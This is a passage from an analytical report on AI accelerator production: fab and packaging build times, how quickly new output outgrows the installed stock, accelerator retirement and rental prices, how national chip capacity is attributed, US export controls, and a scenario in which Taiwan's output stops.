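Packaging equipment also took a long time to deliver, at least seven to nine months in July 2026, according to Chen, and TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers. Machines that TSMC ordered that month would therefore arrive in February 2027 at the earliest.

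### How TSMC expanded packaging

TSMC's CoWoS capacity roughly doubled during 2025, which is the best evidence of how fast a bottleneck can ease. SemiWiki's *TSMC’s 2024 Sustainability Report* described the increase to 75,000 wafers a month as six months ahead of schedule and credited partnerships with the packaging firms ASE and Amkor. Those partnerships may explain why capacity reached the top of the analysts' year-end range so early.

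Even with packaging capacity doubling in a year, TSMC took about two years to get from the first shortage to some spare capacity, and packaging was tight again by mid-2026.

Over a longer period, packaging capacity has grown much faster than logic capacity. TSMC plans to increase CoWoS capacity by 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, which would multiply it by 19. Its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity is growing by 25% a year, which would only triple it over the same period. This is likely partly because packaging can use simpler buildings. In August 2024 TSMC bought a former LCD factory in Tainan. Tom's Hardware reports that the site should exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, more than TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity two years earlier.

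### Building a new fab

Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a leading-edge fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. CNAS puts construction at two to four years, and sometimes longer. Clean rooms account for much of the work because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip.

TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan was a fast project. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*, TSMC broke ground in January 2018 and began installing equipment a year later. Installing more than 1,300 machines took eight months. After test production, volume production of 5-nanometre chips began in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years after groundbreaking.

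Projects abroad have taken longer:

| Fab | Under construction | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Taiwan | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | just over 2 years |
| First Arizona fab | April 2021 | Last quarter of 2024 | about 3½ years |
| Second Arizona fab | by 2023 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | about 4 years |
| Second Kumamoto fab, Japan | by January 2025 | 2028 (planned) | 3 years or more |

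A fab's capacity can keep growing after volume production starts. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, as planned according to a 2023 account by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. TSMC was still increasing the fab's capacity in 2026, by a factor of 1.8 that year.

Slow construction explains only part of the longer times abroad. When investors asked for a schedule for the next Arizona fabs, Wei said it depended on the market and customer demand. TSMC has since brought forward its second Arizona fab. In April 2026 it planned to start volume production there in the second half of 2027. By October it was installing equipment and aiming for the third quarter of that year, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). At the same time it announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. This is faster than Wei's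 own rule, perhaps because TSMC already has a large cluster of fabs there.

TSMC also built or converted nine fab phases, or sections of a plant, a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. This adds more capacity when the phases are finished, but it does not make each fab much quicker to build.

Investment decisions affect chip supply for years, as the current shortage shows. CNAS found that TSMC and the major memory makers spent less on buildings and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the rush for accelerators that followed ChatGPT. TSMC then raised its budget for 2026 to $60–64 billion, but any new fab it starts with this money will probably not produce much before 2028 or 2029.

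Some of this delay came from commercial caution. Chipmakers remembered the pandemic, when customers ordered twice as much as they needed and left them with idle factories. Wei has said that his customers' forecasts are honest but cannot all be true at once. A government could remove this reason for waiting by guaranteeing to buy the output, so the first year or two of a national programme might go faster than TSMC's record suggests.

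A manufacturer that doesn't yet have the process needs even more time. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, such as its A14, and to build and ramp up the capacity for it. Chinese firms can copy known methods, but they can't buy the EUV machines that TSMC relies on.

Even buyers with access to those machines face a wait if they want more than ASML planned to build. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC foresaw no bottleneck because it plans its purchases with suppliers well in advance. A government that suddenly decided to expand production would not have made such plans, so it would have to wait unless it could take machines meant for other buyers.

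### When power and buildings set the pace

The number of running accelerators is the smaller of the number delivered and the number that finished data centres can power and cool. CNAS judges that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production became the tighter limit in 2026. The main limit varies by company, though. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had shifted from power to chips.

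The two limits also influence each other. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer accelerators, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. The earlier power shortage may have caused part of the 2026 chip shortage. TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 work out to about 1.1 gigawatts per million H100-equivalents, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Huawei's accelerators in the working buildings at Horinger need about 2.1 gigawatts per million H100-equivalents. On these figures, China needs about twice as much electricity to get the same computing power from its own accelerators.

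Data centres can be built much faster than fabs. In 2024 xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a site for 100,000 accelerators in about four months, partly by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. A site that depends on a new power line or power station can take years. Owners can also add computing capacity without a new grid connection by replacing older accelerators in existing data centres.

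Electrical power matters most in a sudden surge. Over five years, a state can build data centres while it builds fabs, which usually take longer. Over one year, a state that has packaged a large stockpile of chips could run out of places to install the accelerators. Empty buildings with power already connected would get them working months sooner, but a count of accelerators or factories would not include these buildings.

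### Whether AI could shorten these times

Most of the durations above come from factories that human engineers designed and tuned. AI systems can already take on a large share of engineering work, so a state with good AI might adapt chip designs, find the causes of defects and bring new equipment into use faster. If so, conversion times from 2020 or even 2025 would overstate how long other countries have to respond.

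The most direct evidence that AI can shorten this process comes from TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports that the company used AI to compare and adjust the settings of new machines, which cut the time needed to validate them and reach volume production by more than 20%. Fab 18 took about 16 months to go from its first machine to volume production, so a 20% cut would have saved about three of the project's roughly 28 months. Construction took up the first year, and no published evidence suggests that AI has made construction much faster.

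Wafer processing might have more room for improvement, because wafers spend much of their time waiting. Many machines process wafers in batches of 25, which then wait while a lithography machine prints each wafer in turn. Atsuyoshi Koike, who runs the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, argues that processing wafers one at a time at every step would be much quicker but would use the machines less efficiently. A government in a hurry might accept lower total output to get its first accelerators sooner. TSMC uses scheduling algorithms to reduce idle time but has not published the results.

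Higher yields would help most, especially at CXMT, because they add accelerators without new construction. AI could probably speed up the search for defects, but engineers still have to run wafers to see whether a fix worked. A fab with a three-month cycle can run four full trials in sequence each year, while SMIC's six-month cycle allows only two, though shorter partial trials help somewhat. For now, it seems reasonable to expect AI to shorten these timelines by months rather than years.

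### What a state could add in 3, 12 and 36 months

The table assumes that a government decides today to make as many accelerators as it can. Extra output by a given date depends on the time left after the first new wafers have gone through the factory:

extra accelerators = extra output per month × (months since the decision − months from wafer to package)

If a fab switches to AI chips immediately, then after a year it will have produced at most seven or eight months of extra output at TSMC's speed, or four months at SMIC's. Getting the accelerators into working data centres takes about four more months.

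| Time | Where extra accelerators could come from | Likely amount | Why not more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Stored dies and HBM; finished accelerators in storage | As many as the stockpile allows; otherwise almost none | New wafers take 4–5 months at TSMC and 8 at SMIC |
| 12 months | Logic lines switched from phones and PCs; HBM and packaging equipment ordered before the decision | A few per cent above existing plans for buyers of Korean HBM, or more if each accelerator has less memory | Newly ordered HBM lines need at least 16 months to add accelerators |
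| 36 months | Converted DRAM lines, new packaging plants and the first output of fabs begun at the start | Possibly several times current output, if HBM grows as fast as TSMC plans to expand packaging | New fabs need 3–5 years for full output; data centres need power |

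## How fast new output outweighs the existing stock

At the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old. A year's output now exceeds everything made before it, so a count of AI chips goes out of date within months. How long new output continues to exceed the existing stock depends on how fast output grows and how long the chips keep working.

### The stock-and-flow equation

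Over any period, the installed stock changes by the number of accelerators added minus the number that go out of use:

change in stock = output − retirements

For a single country, "output" has to include imports and exclude exports. The United States, for example, imports most of the accelerators it adds, so losing Taiwan's output would sharply slow the growth of the US stock.

Suppose the stock grows by a factor G in a year and few accelerators retire. The old accelerators then make up 1/G of the stock at the end of the year, and the new ones make up the rest:

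share made during the year = 1 − 1/G

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. With G = 3, chips added that year make up two-thirds of the year-end stock, or about 13 million. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates total 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2023 and 5.3 million in 2024, which also leaves about 13 million of the 20 million for 2025.

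Retiring old chips would make the new share slightly larger. If a tenth of the old accelerators had gone out of use during 2025 and the stock had still tripled, 70% of the year-end stock would have been new.

### Growth rates

Published growth rates for AI computing power differ mainly because they cover different years. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The 3.3-fold rate quoted earlier is for quarterly sales by all the major designers since 2022, and it includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

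If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, within a few years the stock will grow at the same rate, and 60% of it will be less than a year old at any time. In 2026 the world would add 33 million H100-equivalents to the existing 20 million, so 62% of the stock would be new. The 33 million estimate seems about right, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make 23 million in 2026, and Nvidia has about two-thirds of the world's total.

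The latest data could support either a slowdown or a speed-up. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales in July. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as all the designers together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

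Money is the more likely limit over several years. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power than it did the year before, so the computing power they buy grows about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and says rapid growth after that is not guaranteed. If spending stayed flat, the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as the chips improved, about 1.3-fold a year.

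The table shows how much of the stock would be new after different periods, ignoring retirements:

| Yearly growth of the stock | New after 3 months | New after 1 year | New after 3 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, as in 2025 | 24% | 67% | 96% | 8 months |
| 2.5-fold, like sales since 2024 | 20% | 60% | 94% | 9 months |
| 1.3-fold, with flat spending | 6% | 23% | 54% | 2.6 years |

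At 2.5-fold growth, the world's stock doubles in about the time it takes to turn a blank wafer into a running accelerator. If a government orders more accelerators in response to a rival's stock, that stock will therefore have roughly doubled by the time they arrive, provided the rival has kept pace with the world.

Fast growth also means that many accelerators are still waiting to be installed. The figure of 20 million H100-equivalents measures sales. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes two, about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks.

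### Why accelerators retire

Accelerators go out of use when they break, when newer models make them obsolete, or when their electricity and space are worth more than the work they do. For now, retirements have little effect on the world total. Nvidia has sold about a million A100s since 2022, including a version for China, but they equal only 320,000 H100-equivalents. Losing all of them would shrink the end-2025 stock by less than 2%. Retirements would matter more if production slowed or stopped, because existing accelerators would then be most of what a country had.

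Public figures on how often AI chips physically fail are scarce. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, during which faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times. That is about 9 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, since technicians can often reset or repair a faulty GPU. But these GPUs were fairly new, and the rate could rise as they age.

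Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading accelerator's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. This is a poor measure of when accelerators go out of use, because owners can move them to less demanding work, such as running finished models.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with cooling and other equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 14 cents an hour, a small fraction of the rent it earns. The larger drawback of keeping an old accelerator is that it takes up space and power that a newer one could use. Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computing per watt as the A100, so an owner with a full building has good reason to replace its A100s, but only if it can get newer accelerators.

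### What company accounts show

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life. A $30,000 server costs $10,000 a year over three years but $5,000 a year over six, so assuming a longer life makes current profits look better. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses raised their assumed server life from three or four years to six by 2023–24, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

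Amazon extended the useful life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, which reduced that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. A year later it went back to five years for some of them, the newsletter Deep Quarry reports. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in one quarter. The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon's explanation that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta, by contrast, extended the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in 2025, which cut its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion, Hudson Labs found.

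Some investors think all these schedules are too long. Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before 2008, argues that AI servers have an economic life of only two or three years. He estimates that big technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument by the analyst Brightman, who considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital.

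That test makes sense for a company deciding whether to buy an accelerator, but it is little help in deciding when to switch one off. By then the company has already spent the purchase price, so it is better off keeping the accelerator running as long as it earns more than its running costs and nothing better could take its place. A bad investment can therefore still add to a country's computing power for years. Amazon's early retirements are better evidence of short lives, because Amazon took equipment out of use. But its figures cover servers and networking equipment generally, so they don't show how many accelerators it retired.

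### Rental prices in 2026

The rent for an H100 rose in 2026, when it should have been very low if accelerators became obsolete within three years. According to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. A B200 cost $6.75 an hour but has about 2.5 times the arithmetic performance, so its price was about $2.70 per H100-equivalent, and customers were paying more for the same peak computing power on the older chip.

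Those prices come from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, and fluctuate a lot. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that transaction prices in mid-October averaged well below the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour. The general rise is better established than any single price. Epoch AI put the increase in GPU rents at about 30% by May, and CNAS reported that the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier.

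Even the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, is in demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March, even though suppliers had listed 13% more of them and the price had risen 20%. CoreWeave signed new A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. 박 (2026), in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, presents these contracts as evidence against Burry.

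Ornn's price for a five-year A100 rental is only 20% below its one-month price, although the A100 would be more than eleven years old when the rental ended. This is weaker evidence than CoreWeave's contracts, because analysts set the five-year price and nobody has to rent at it.

High rents in 2026 partly reflect the shortage of new accelerators, so they don't prove that old ones would stay valuable if supply caught up. But a halt in production would also cause a shortage, so the rents are relevant to that case. CNAS reports that Meta is already planning to keep some older data centres longer because it can't get new servers fast enough.

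### If production stopped

The table shows estimates of how much of the world's accelerator stock from the end of 2025 would remain if production stopped. The first two rows assume that each year's accelerators retire together at the end of their third or sixth year.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year life, the top of Burry's range | 92% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
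| Six-year life, as in many company accounts | 100% | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| 9% fail each year, from Meta's figures | 91% | 83% | 75% | 62% |

Even with a three-year life, two-thirds of the stock would remain after two years, because two-thirds of it was new at the start. The last row is probably closest to what would happen. Without new models, accelerators would not become obsolete, and owners would keep using any that worked. They could also repair broken servers with parts from others. A country whose supply was cut off would therefore keep most of its computing power for several years, unless failures rose steeply as the accelerators aged.

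### A catch-up example

Suppose an agreement froze the American stock at its level from the end of 2025, allowing only replacements for broken accelerators. That stock is about 14 million H100-equivalents, based on a world total of 20 million and a US share of 72% from customs records. How long would a rival need to make that many?

At 0.88 million a year, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026, it would need about 16 years. At 12–18 million a year, Epoch AI's rough scenario for Huawei in 2030, it would need 9 to 14 months.

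This calculation leaves out several things, including the accelerators China already has. Subtracting its legal stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and perhaps 660,000 smuggled ones shortens the 16 years to 14, and the faster case to between 8 and 12 months.

The slow case also assumes that accelerators last for well over a decade. If they last six years, a rival making 0.88 million a year would never catch up. After six years it would be retiring as many as it made, and its stock would level off at 5.3 million:

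highest stock at constant output = yearly output × useful life

By the same formula, the United States would have to replace about 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year to stay at 14 million, so a freeze that allowed no replacements would slowly shrink its stock.

Output is also unlikely to stay constant. Huawei's output could fall in 2027, once its stockpile of foreign memory runs out, before it rises. A rough path would be 0.88 million in 2026, 0.5 million in 2027, 1 million in 2028, about 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030. The figures for 2027 and 2029 are guesses to fill gaps in the forecast. If output followed this path and few chips were retired, China's stock would pass the frozen American stock around the middle of 2030.

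The example also leaves out exports, the four months or so that installation takes, and differences in memory and software.

The freeze matters more than any of these. If the leader is still adding accelerators, the rival gains only the difference between the two rates:

years to catch up = (leader's stock − rival's stock) ÷ (rival's yearly additions − leader's yearly additions)

A rival that is 12 million chips behind and adds 15 million a year catches up in about ten months if the leader adds none. If the leader is allowed to add 10 million a year, catching up takes almost two and a half years. With no limit, the United States would add about 24 million in 2026 if it kept its 72% share, so even a rival making 18 million a year would fall further behind.

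### When each count misleads

The installed stock is the better measure of what a country can do now or within a few months. Production capacity matters more over longer periods, especially if output is growing quickly or an agreement restricts the other side.

On the path above, a count of accelerators alone would be misleading at the start of 2029. China would have about 4 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the frozen American stock, but would be about a year and a half from overtaking it. Inspectors who also counted memory production would have a better chance of predicting this, because the new memory lines would have to be in place before the accelerators.

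A count of capacity alone can be just as misleading in a short crisis. Suppose one country has 14 million H100-equivalents and no factories, while another has 2 million and factories that can make 15 million a year. The second country looks much stronger by capacity, but after three months it would have fewer than 6 million, even if it installed every accelerator the day it was finished. It would need about ten months to catch up, and anything decided before then would depend mostly on the accelerators the two countries had at the start.

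## Whose capacity counts when factories are abroad

Most countries have some of the factories needed to make an accelerator, but not all of them. Several countries could claim the capacity to make the same accelerator: the one where the factory stands, the one whose company owns it, the one that supplies its designs and orders, or the one that can stop production by withholding machines, software or licences.

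### Four answers for five countries

Location is the easiest to establish and matters most in a war. Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, while the United States had 0% in 2022. Bloomberg Economics later put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic at 62% (Insurance Journal, 2026). New fabs elsewhere are unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the two sources probably define "advanced" differently.

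The company that owns a factory decides on new investment, and it may be based in another country. Taiwan's TSMC owns fabs in Arizona, and the American company Micron makes its HBM in Asia. A company's nationality here has to be defined by where it has its headquarters rather than by who holds its shares, because foreign investors hold roughly 70% of TSMC's.

In peacetime, the best guide to where accelerators go is who designed and ordered them. Epoch AI's component data credit each wafer to the company that designed the chip. By that measure, the United States had most of the world's capacity in late 2025, because American designers used most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging. But a government can override an order, and a blockade can stop it from being delivered.

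The answer changes again if capacity is credited to whoever can stop production. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the US sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from America and its allies.

The table gives rough rankings for all four measures:

| Country | Location | Ownership | Designs and orders | Power to stop production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1st (most logic and CoWoS) | 1st (TSMC) | Very little | 3rd (wafers, packaging) |
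| South Korea | 2nd (most HBM) | 2nd (SK hynix, Samsung) | Very little | 4th (HBM) |
| China | 3rd (small but complete chain) | 4th (SMIC, CXMT) | 2nd (Huawei and others) | 5th (raw materials) |
| United States | 4th (logic, almost no HBM) | 3rd (Micron, Intel) | 1st (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD) | 1st (machines, design software, export law) |
| Netherlands | None | None | None | 2nd (lithography) |

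The United States moves from fourth to first, and the Netherlands from unranked to second. China ranks above the United States by location, even though the United States makes more advanced logic, because the scarcest component sets the limit. China can make some complete accelerators from parts produced within its borders, while the United States can make hardly any.

All of this treats each country as acting alone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares China with a group made up of the United States and its main allies. The group looks much stronger than the United States by itself, but that advantage holds only if its members would share their output in a crisis.

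### What the United States makes at home

When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month, or about 4% of the world's leading-edge wafers today. That would still be enough for more than 5 million accelerators a year, close to Nvidia's expected output for 2026, if TSMC used the whole fab for them and each had two 800 mm² dies, at a 70% yield. Intel also makes advanced logic in Arizona, mostly for its own processors.

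The United States could make millions of dies a year but almost no finished accelerators without help from Asia, because it is short of both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity. SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea, and Micron makes its own mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Intel has a plant in New Mexico that can join logic dies and HBM, but when Nvidia showed its first Arizona-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

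Companies have announced plans to fill both gaps:

| Component | Plans for US production |
|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC: six Arizona fabs in its 2025 plan, eventually with about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Samsung: a new fab in Taylor, Texas, with an order for Tesla's AI chips |
| HBM | SK hynix: a plant in Indiana to stack and package HBM from 2028. Micron: memory fabs in Idaho, with HBM packaging to follow |
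| Advanced packaging | Amkor: a plant in Arizona from early 2028. TSMC: two plants in Arizona |

The Indiana plant will stack dies that SK hynix makes in South Korea, so it will not end the dependence on Korean fabs. American production also often costs over 25% more than Taiwan's, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that American self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic and recommends second suppliers, mineral reserves and selected new factories instead.

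By about 2029, the United States could plausibly have all three steps on its soil, though with capacity far below its demand. It would then overtake China in the table above when capacity is counted by location, unless Chinese memory production had grown faster by then.

### Who can stop a factory

ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government has not allowed it. Since 2023 the Netherlands has also required licences for the better versions of ASML's older immersion machines, which SMIC uses to make 7-nanometre chips. The United States has leverage over ASML because the company makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA dominate other kinds of chipmaking equipment. Japan would also rank high, since it supplies much of the light-sensitive chemical that fabs use to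 print circuits.

US controls now cover most of the chip supply chain. *China's Semiconductor Strategy and the AI Chip Race* (2025) describes how the government in October 2022 restricted advanced chips, the equipment to make them and the work of Americans at Chinese chip plants. The main legal tool outside US borders is the foreign direct product rule. As the blog Law in Action explains, it allows the United States to regulate foreign-made products if American technology, software or equipment went into them. The rule applies only to the products and buyers that US regulations list, but nearly every advanced fab uses some American equipment.

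The HBM controls of December 2024 show that the United States can decide who buys from factories in South Korea. Non-American companies made most of the HBM that China was buying, and none of it passed through the United States. Washington nevertheless required licences for sales by Samsung and SK hynix, on the ground that their factories use American technology. The controls cover HBM stacks sold separately, while stacks already inside an accelerator come under the rules for chips.

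A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives the US government more say over whose designs a foreign fab can make. Fabs and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule leaves fewer ways to prove otherwise. A Chinese designer could therefore lose access to TSMC even if TSMC had room and wanted the business, so capacity counted by who places the orders depends partly on US approval.

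China could also obstruct US chip production, though it has less leverage. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. China also makes roughly half the world's printed circuit boards, which AI accelerators need to function. According to *Chained to China* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025), losing China's boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors.

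### How long a fab can run alone

Blocking new machines limits a fab's growth but doesn't stop it from using the machines it already has. SMIC, for example, still uses the immersion machines it bought before the controls tightened. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the equipment controls make large-scale production more costly for China.

Withholding parts and service goes further. Lithography machines need replacement lenses, light-source parts and software fixes, and manufacturers keep engineers near large fabs to provide them. After the October 2022 controls, American toolmakers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. YMTC still kept its fabs running, at least in the short run, and bought more Chinese tools.

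Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how long an advanced fab could run without foreign supplies. Chemicals would probably run out first, since many of the light-sensitive ones keep for less than a year, which limits stockpiling. Machines would last longer because technicians could strip some for parts, but output and yield would fall. A fair guess is that a fab could run for months without foreign chemicals, or for a few years with declining output if it lacked only foreign parts and service.

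A veto also weakens as the target finds substitutes. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. That is believable for ordinary equipment and materials, where Chinese suppliers gained customers who could no longer buy American products. It is much less believable for EUV, where China still has no machine in commercial use. An agreement that credited the Netherlands or the United States with capacity because of a veto would need to revise that credit every few years.

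### How sales turn capacity into stock

One country's production can become another's installed stock, as with Nvidia's H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan to an American design. Under the export arrangement with China, the chip then goes to the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff, and from there to the Chinese buyer. It adds to China's installed stock, but the fab that made it remains in Taiwan.

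The US government began reviewing H200 exports case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). One condition, according to Epoch AI, is that an exporter must show that its sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers.

That is hard to show when memory is sold out. Suppose Nvidia makes 600,000 H200s for China. They would contain about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 290,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The H200s would be worth about 600,000 H100-equivalents and the B300s about 730,000, so American customers could have had more computing power from the same memory. The condition makes more sense for H200s that Nvidia has already built, or for memory that it cannot use in newer models.

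Few of the chips had arrived by summer. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong, where they were to stay, lacks the electricity to run them. Beijing was also holding back imports to protect its own chipmakers, so sales needed the approval of both governments.

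On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $28,000 each, the average price that Epoch AI used for earlier Hopper chips, that is about 86,000 chips, with a tenth of the computing power that Huawei is expected to produce in all of 2026.

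The same figure casts some doubt on the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. At that price they would have cost about $17 billion, seven times the quarter's licensed sales, and exports before mid-July were minimal. Nvidia may have booked some sales to buyers in other countries, or may still own part of the stock. The reported number of chips could also be too high.

As of early December, the United States had stopped short of withdrawing the H200 licences. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, treats that step as one part of a stricter scenario, along with action against smuggling and remote access. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms:

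| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | US lead in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| More permissive, with rentals through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027, when China still relies heavily on foreign accelerators, policy affects the lead more than China's own chip production does. By 2030, under strict controls, the lead varies more than threefold depending on how much China's factories produce. The comparison measures the American side by location and the Chinese side by use. That is reasonable for judging what Chinese developers can do, but a treaty would need the same definition for both sides.

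Until November 2026, Chinese developers could generally rent restricted accelerators abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new US rule is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the accelerators will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or less than a hundredth of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus.

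### If Taiwan's output stopped

A blockade, war or large earthquake could stop Taiwan's fabs and packaging lines. Accelerators already in data centres elsewhere would keep working, but the supply of new ones would fall off within months, once companies had installed those already packaged and in transit. South Korea's memory makers might have HBM to sell but hardly anywhere to package it.

A simple calculation shows how long the existing stock would matter. Suppose Taiwan's output stops at the end of 2026 and the United States gets no new accelerators at all, while Chinese factories follow the rough path from the previous section and make 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If 9% of accelerators on both sides fail each year, the stocks develop like this:

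| End of year | United States (million H100-equivalents) | China (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38 | 2.7 |
| 2027 | 35 | 3.0 |
| 2028 | 31 | 3.7 |
| 2029 | 29 | 7.4 |
| 2030 | 26 | 22 |

China overtakes the United States in the first half of 2031. The American starting figure assumes that the United States keeps its 72% share of world additions in 2026, though some of those accelerators would not yet have a data center to house them. But the American lead is so large that halving it would make China overtake only about a year earlier.

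Assuming no new American supply is probably too pessimistic. With Korean memory and enough packaging, TSMC's first Arizona fab could provide the logic for more than 13 million H100-equivalents a year. A tenth of that would exceed the 1 million that Huawei is forecast to make with Chinese memory in 2028. Packaging would be the difficulty, because at full output the fab would need about 32,000 packaging wafers a month from Intel, Amkor and others outside Taiwan.

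The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, which relays an analysis by Bloomberg Economics, describes a scenario in which war also curtails South Korean production. The United States would then lose most of its HBM as well as its packaging, leaving little memory to pair with the dies made at the Arizona fab.

The figures in the Chinese column may be too high for similar reasons. China's fabs are on the mainland, so they could keep running through a blockade of Taiwan, but in a war they would almost certainly lose access to foreign chemicals, parts and service. The forecast growth also requires new equipment, some of it Japanese. If those supplies stopped, China might fall well short of 15 million in 2030, and the crossing would come later or not at all.

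### Which economy would suffer more

A chip shortage would do damage far beyond AI. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its researcher Daniel Carey modelled both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling, in which countries stop trading chips with each other.

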